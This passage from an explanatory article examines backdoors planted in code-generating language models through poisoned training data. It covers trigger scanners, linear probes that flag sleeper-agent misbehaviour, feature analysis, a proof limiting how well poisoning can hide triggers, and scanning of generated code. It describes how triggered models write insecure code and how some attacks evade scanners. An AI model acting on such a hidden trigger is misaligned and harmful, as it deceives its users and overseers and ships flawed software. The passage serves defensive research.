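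In the other test, they searched 6 million programs from The Stack for flawed code and fine-tuned a model on what they found. The share of completions that failed to check input rose from 3.4% to 38.2%, but the share that let users put scripts into a web page rose only from 0.5% to 2.3%. The researchers blame the low quality and variety of the public code. An attacker who deliberately wrote many similar files might do better, since programmers had published the flawed code in this test for other reasons.

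### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Finding the trigger makes repair easier, because the developer can then train the model to behave safely when the trigger appears. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to find the trigger without knowing anything about it in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for recurring strings of text, and ranks them by their effect on the model. It found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code.

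The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its basic assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to signs of obsession with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one wouldn't have triggered it. A scanner would probably have similar trouble with Schuster's attack, because an encryption call is unremarkable and appears in only a small share of programs.

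However, a developer may not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off the backdoors it studied, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Tests with many varied prompts might therefore reveal a backdoor by accident. But an attacker can train a model to ignore prompts that only resemble the trigger, as Schuster's team did by including secure examples from other projects.

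Other methods examine the model's internal state as it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that linear probes, which are simple detectors, detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on a measure of how reliably a detector ranks a triggered prompt above an ordinary one. Such a probe can raise an alarm during use even if nobody knows the trigger, but it might fail on a different kind of model or on a backdoor trained to avoid it.

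*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the internal features of models with a backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German after a fixed series of words. Some features separated prompts containing this trigger from others almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off might not remove the backdoor. Switching off certain other features did suppress the backdoor.

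A style-based trigger may leave fewer signs. When Tran and colleagues plotted their model's internal representations, prompts in Yapf's style were mixed in with the others in the early layers and only slightly separate in later ones. They think this is why BEEAR, which relies on a clear separation, didn't work. This doesn't rule out detection, because a trained detector could find differences that a plot misses.

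There is also a theoretical limit on how well an attacker can hide a trigger through data poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model learns a trigger only from which examples the attacker labels as triggers, the trigger can't work like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker needs a training procedure that can learn to distinguish triggers from other inputs using a certain number of labelled examples. A defender with the same number of examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the triggers equally well. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and responds to 1% of other inputs, the defender's model will also miss about 5% of triggers and flag about 1% of other inputs. The attacker therefore cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the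 defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument.

The proof assumes that the defender already has enough examples of the trigger, which she usually lacks. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly. For scraped code, its main practical lesson is to keep the training corpus, because a developer who later finds the attacker's files can use them as the labelled examples the proof requires.

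### Checking the generated code

A programmer can also check code the model generates before using it. The check works the same way whether a flaw came from poisoning, honest mistakes in the training data or the model's own error, and it doesn't require access to the model.

Checking a model's output is easier than filtering its training corpus. The programmer has one program to examine instead of millions, and she knows what it is for. A company can ban ECB in its own software without deciding whether every ECB example on GitHub is harmful. False alarms are also less of a problem, because the programmer can look at the flagged line or ask for another version.

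How well scanning generated code works depends heavily on the scanner. Tran and colleagues used CodeShield, a code scanner from Meta, to check flawed programs written by their 7-billion-parameter model. It caught 74.1% of the programs that let users run commands on the server, but none of those that failed to check input, exposed files outside the intended folder or let users put scripts into a web page. The model wrote the command flaw in 90.7% of triggered cases, so about 23% of its answers in those cases would still have contained a command flaw that CodeShield missed.

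The researchers describe this as evidence that their attack is stealthy. But CodeShield also found none of those three flaws in code written without the trigger, so a more likely explanation is that its rules don't cover them. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if another analyser, CodeQL, found the flaw, so a programmer who used CodeQL with the same rules would have caught every flaw in these results. CodeBreaker's disguised code is a bigger problem, because most of it passed CodeQL.

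Running the code can reveal flaws that pattern-matching rules would miss. To test for ECB, a programmer can encrypt a file made of two identical blocks. If the encrypted blocks are also identical, the program is behaving like ECB, however its author disguised the code. This test is easy to run and reliable, but someone has to think of it in advance, and many flaws have no such simple sign.

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since most of the developers in the studies by Yan's and Oh's teams accepted insecure suggestions from tools that wrote whole passages of code. Automatic checks are even more important for agents, and must happen before a command runs, because an agent can run a harmful command before anyone has read it. In Hu and colleagues' attack, a rule that blocked downloads of programs from unapproved web addresses would probably have stopped the download, even if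 nobody knew that the agent had a backdoor.
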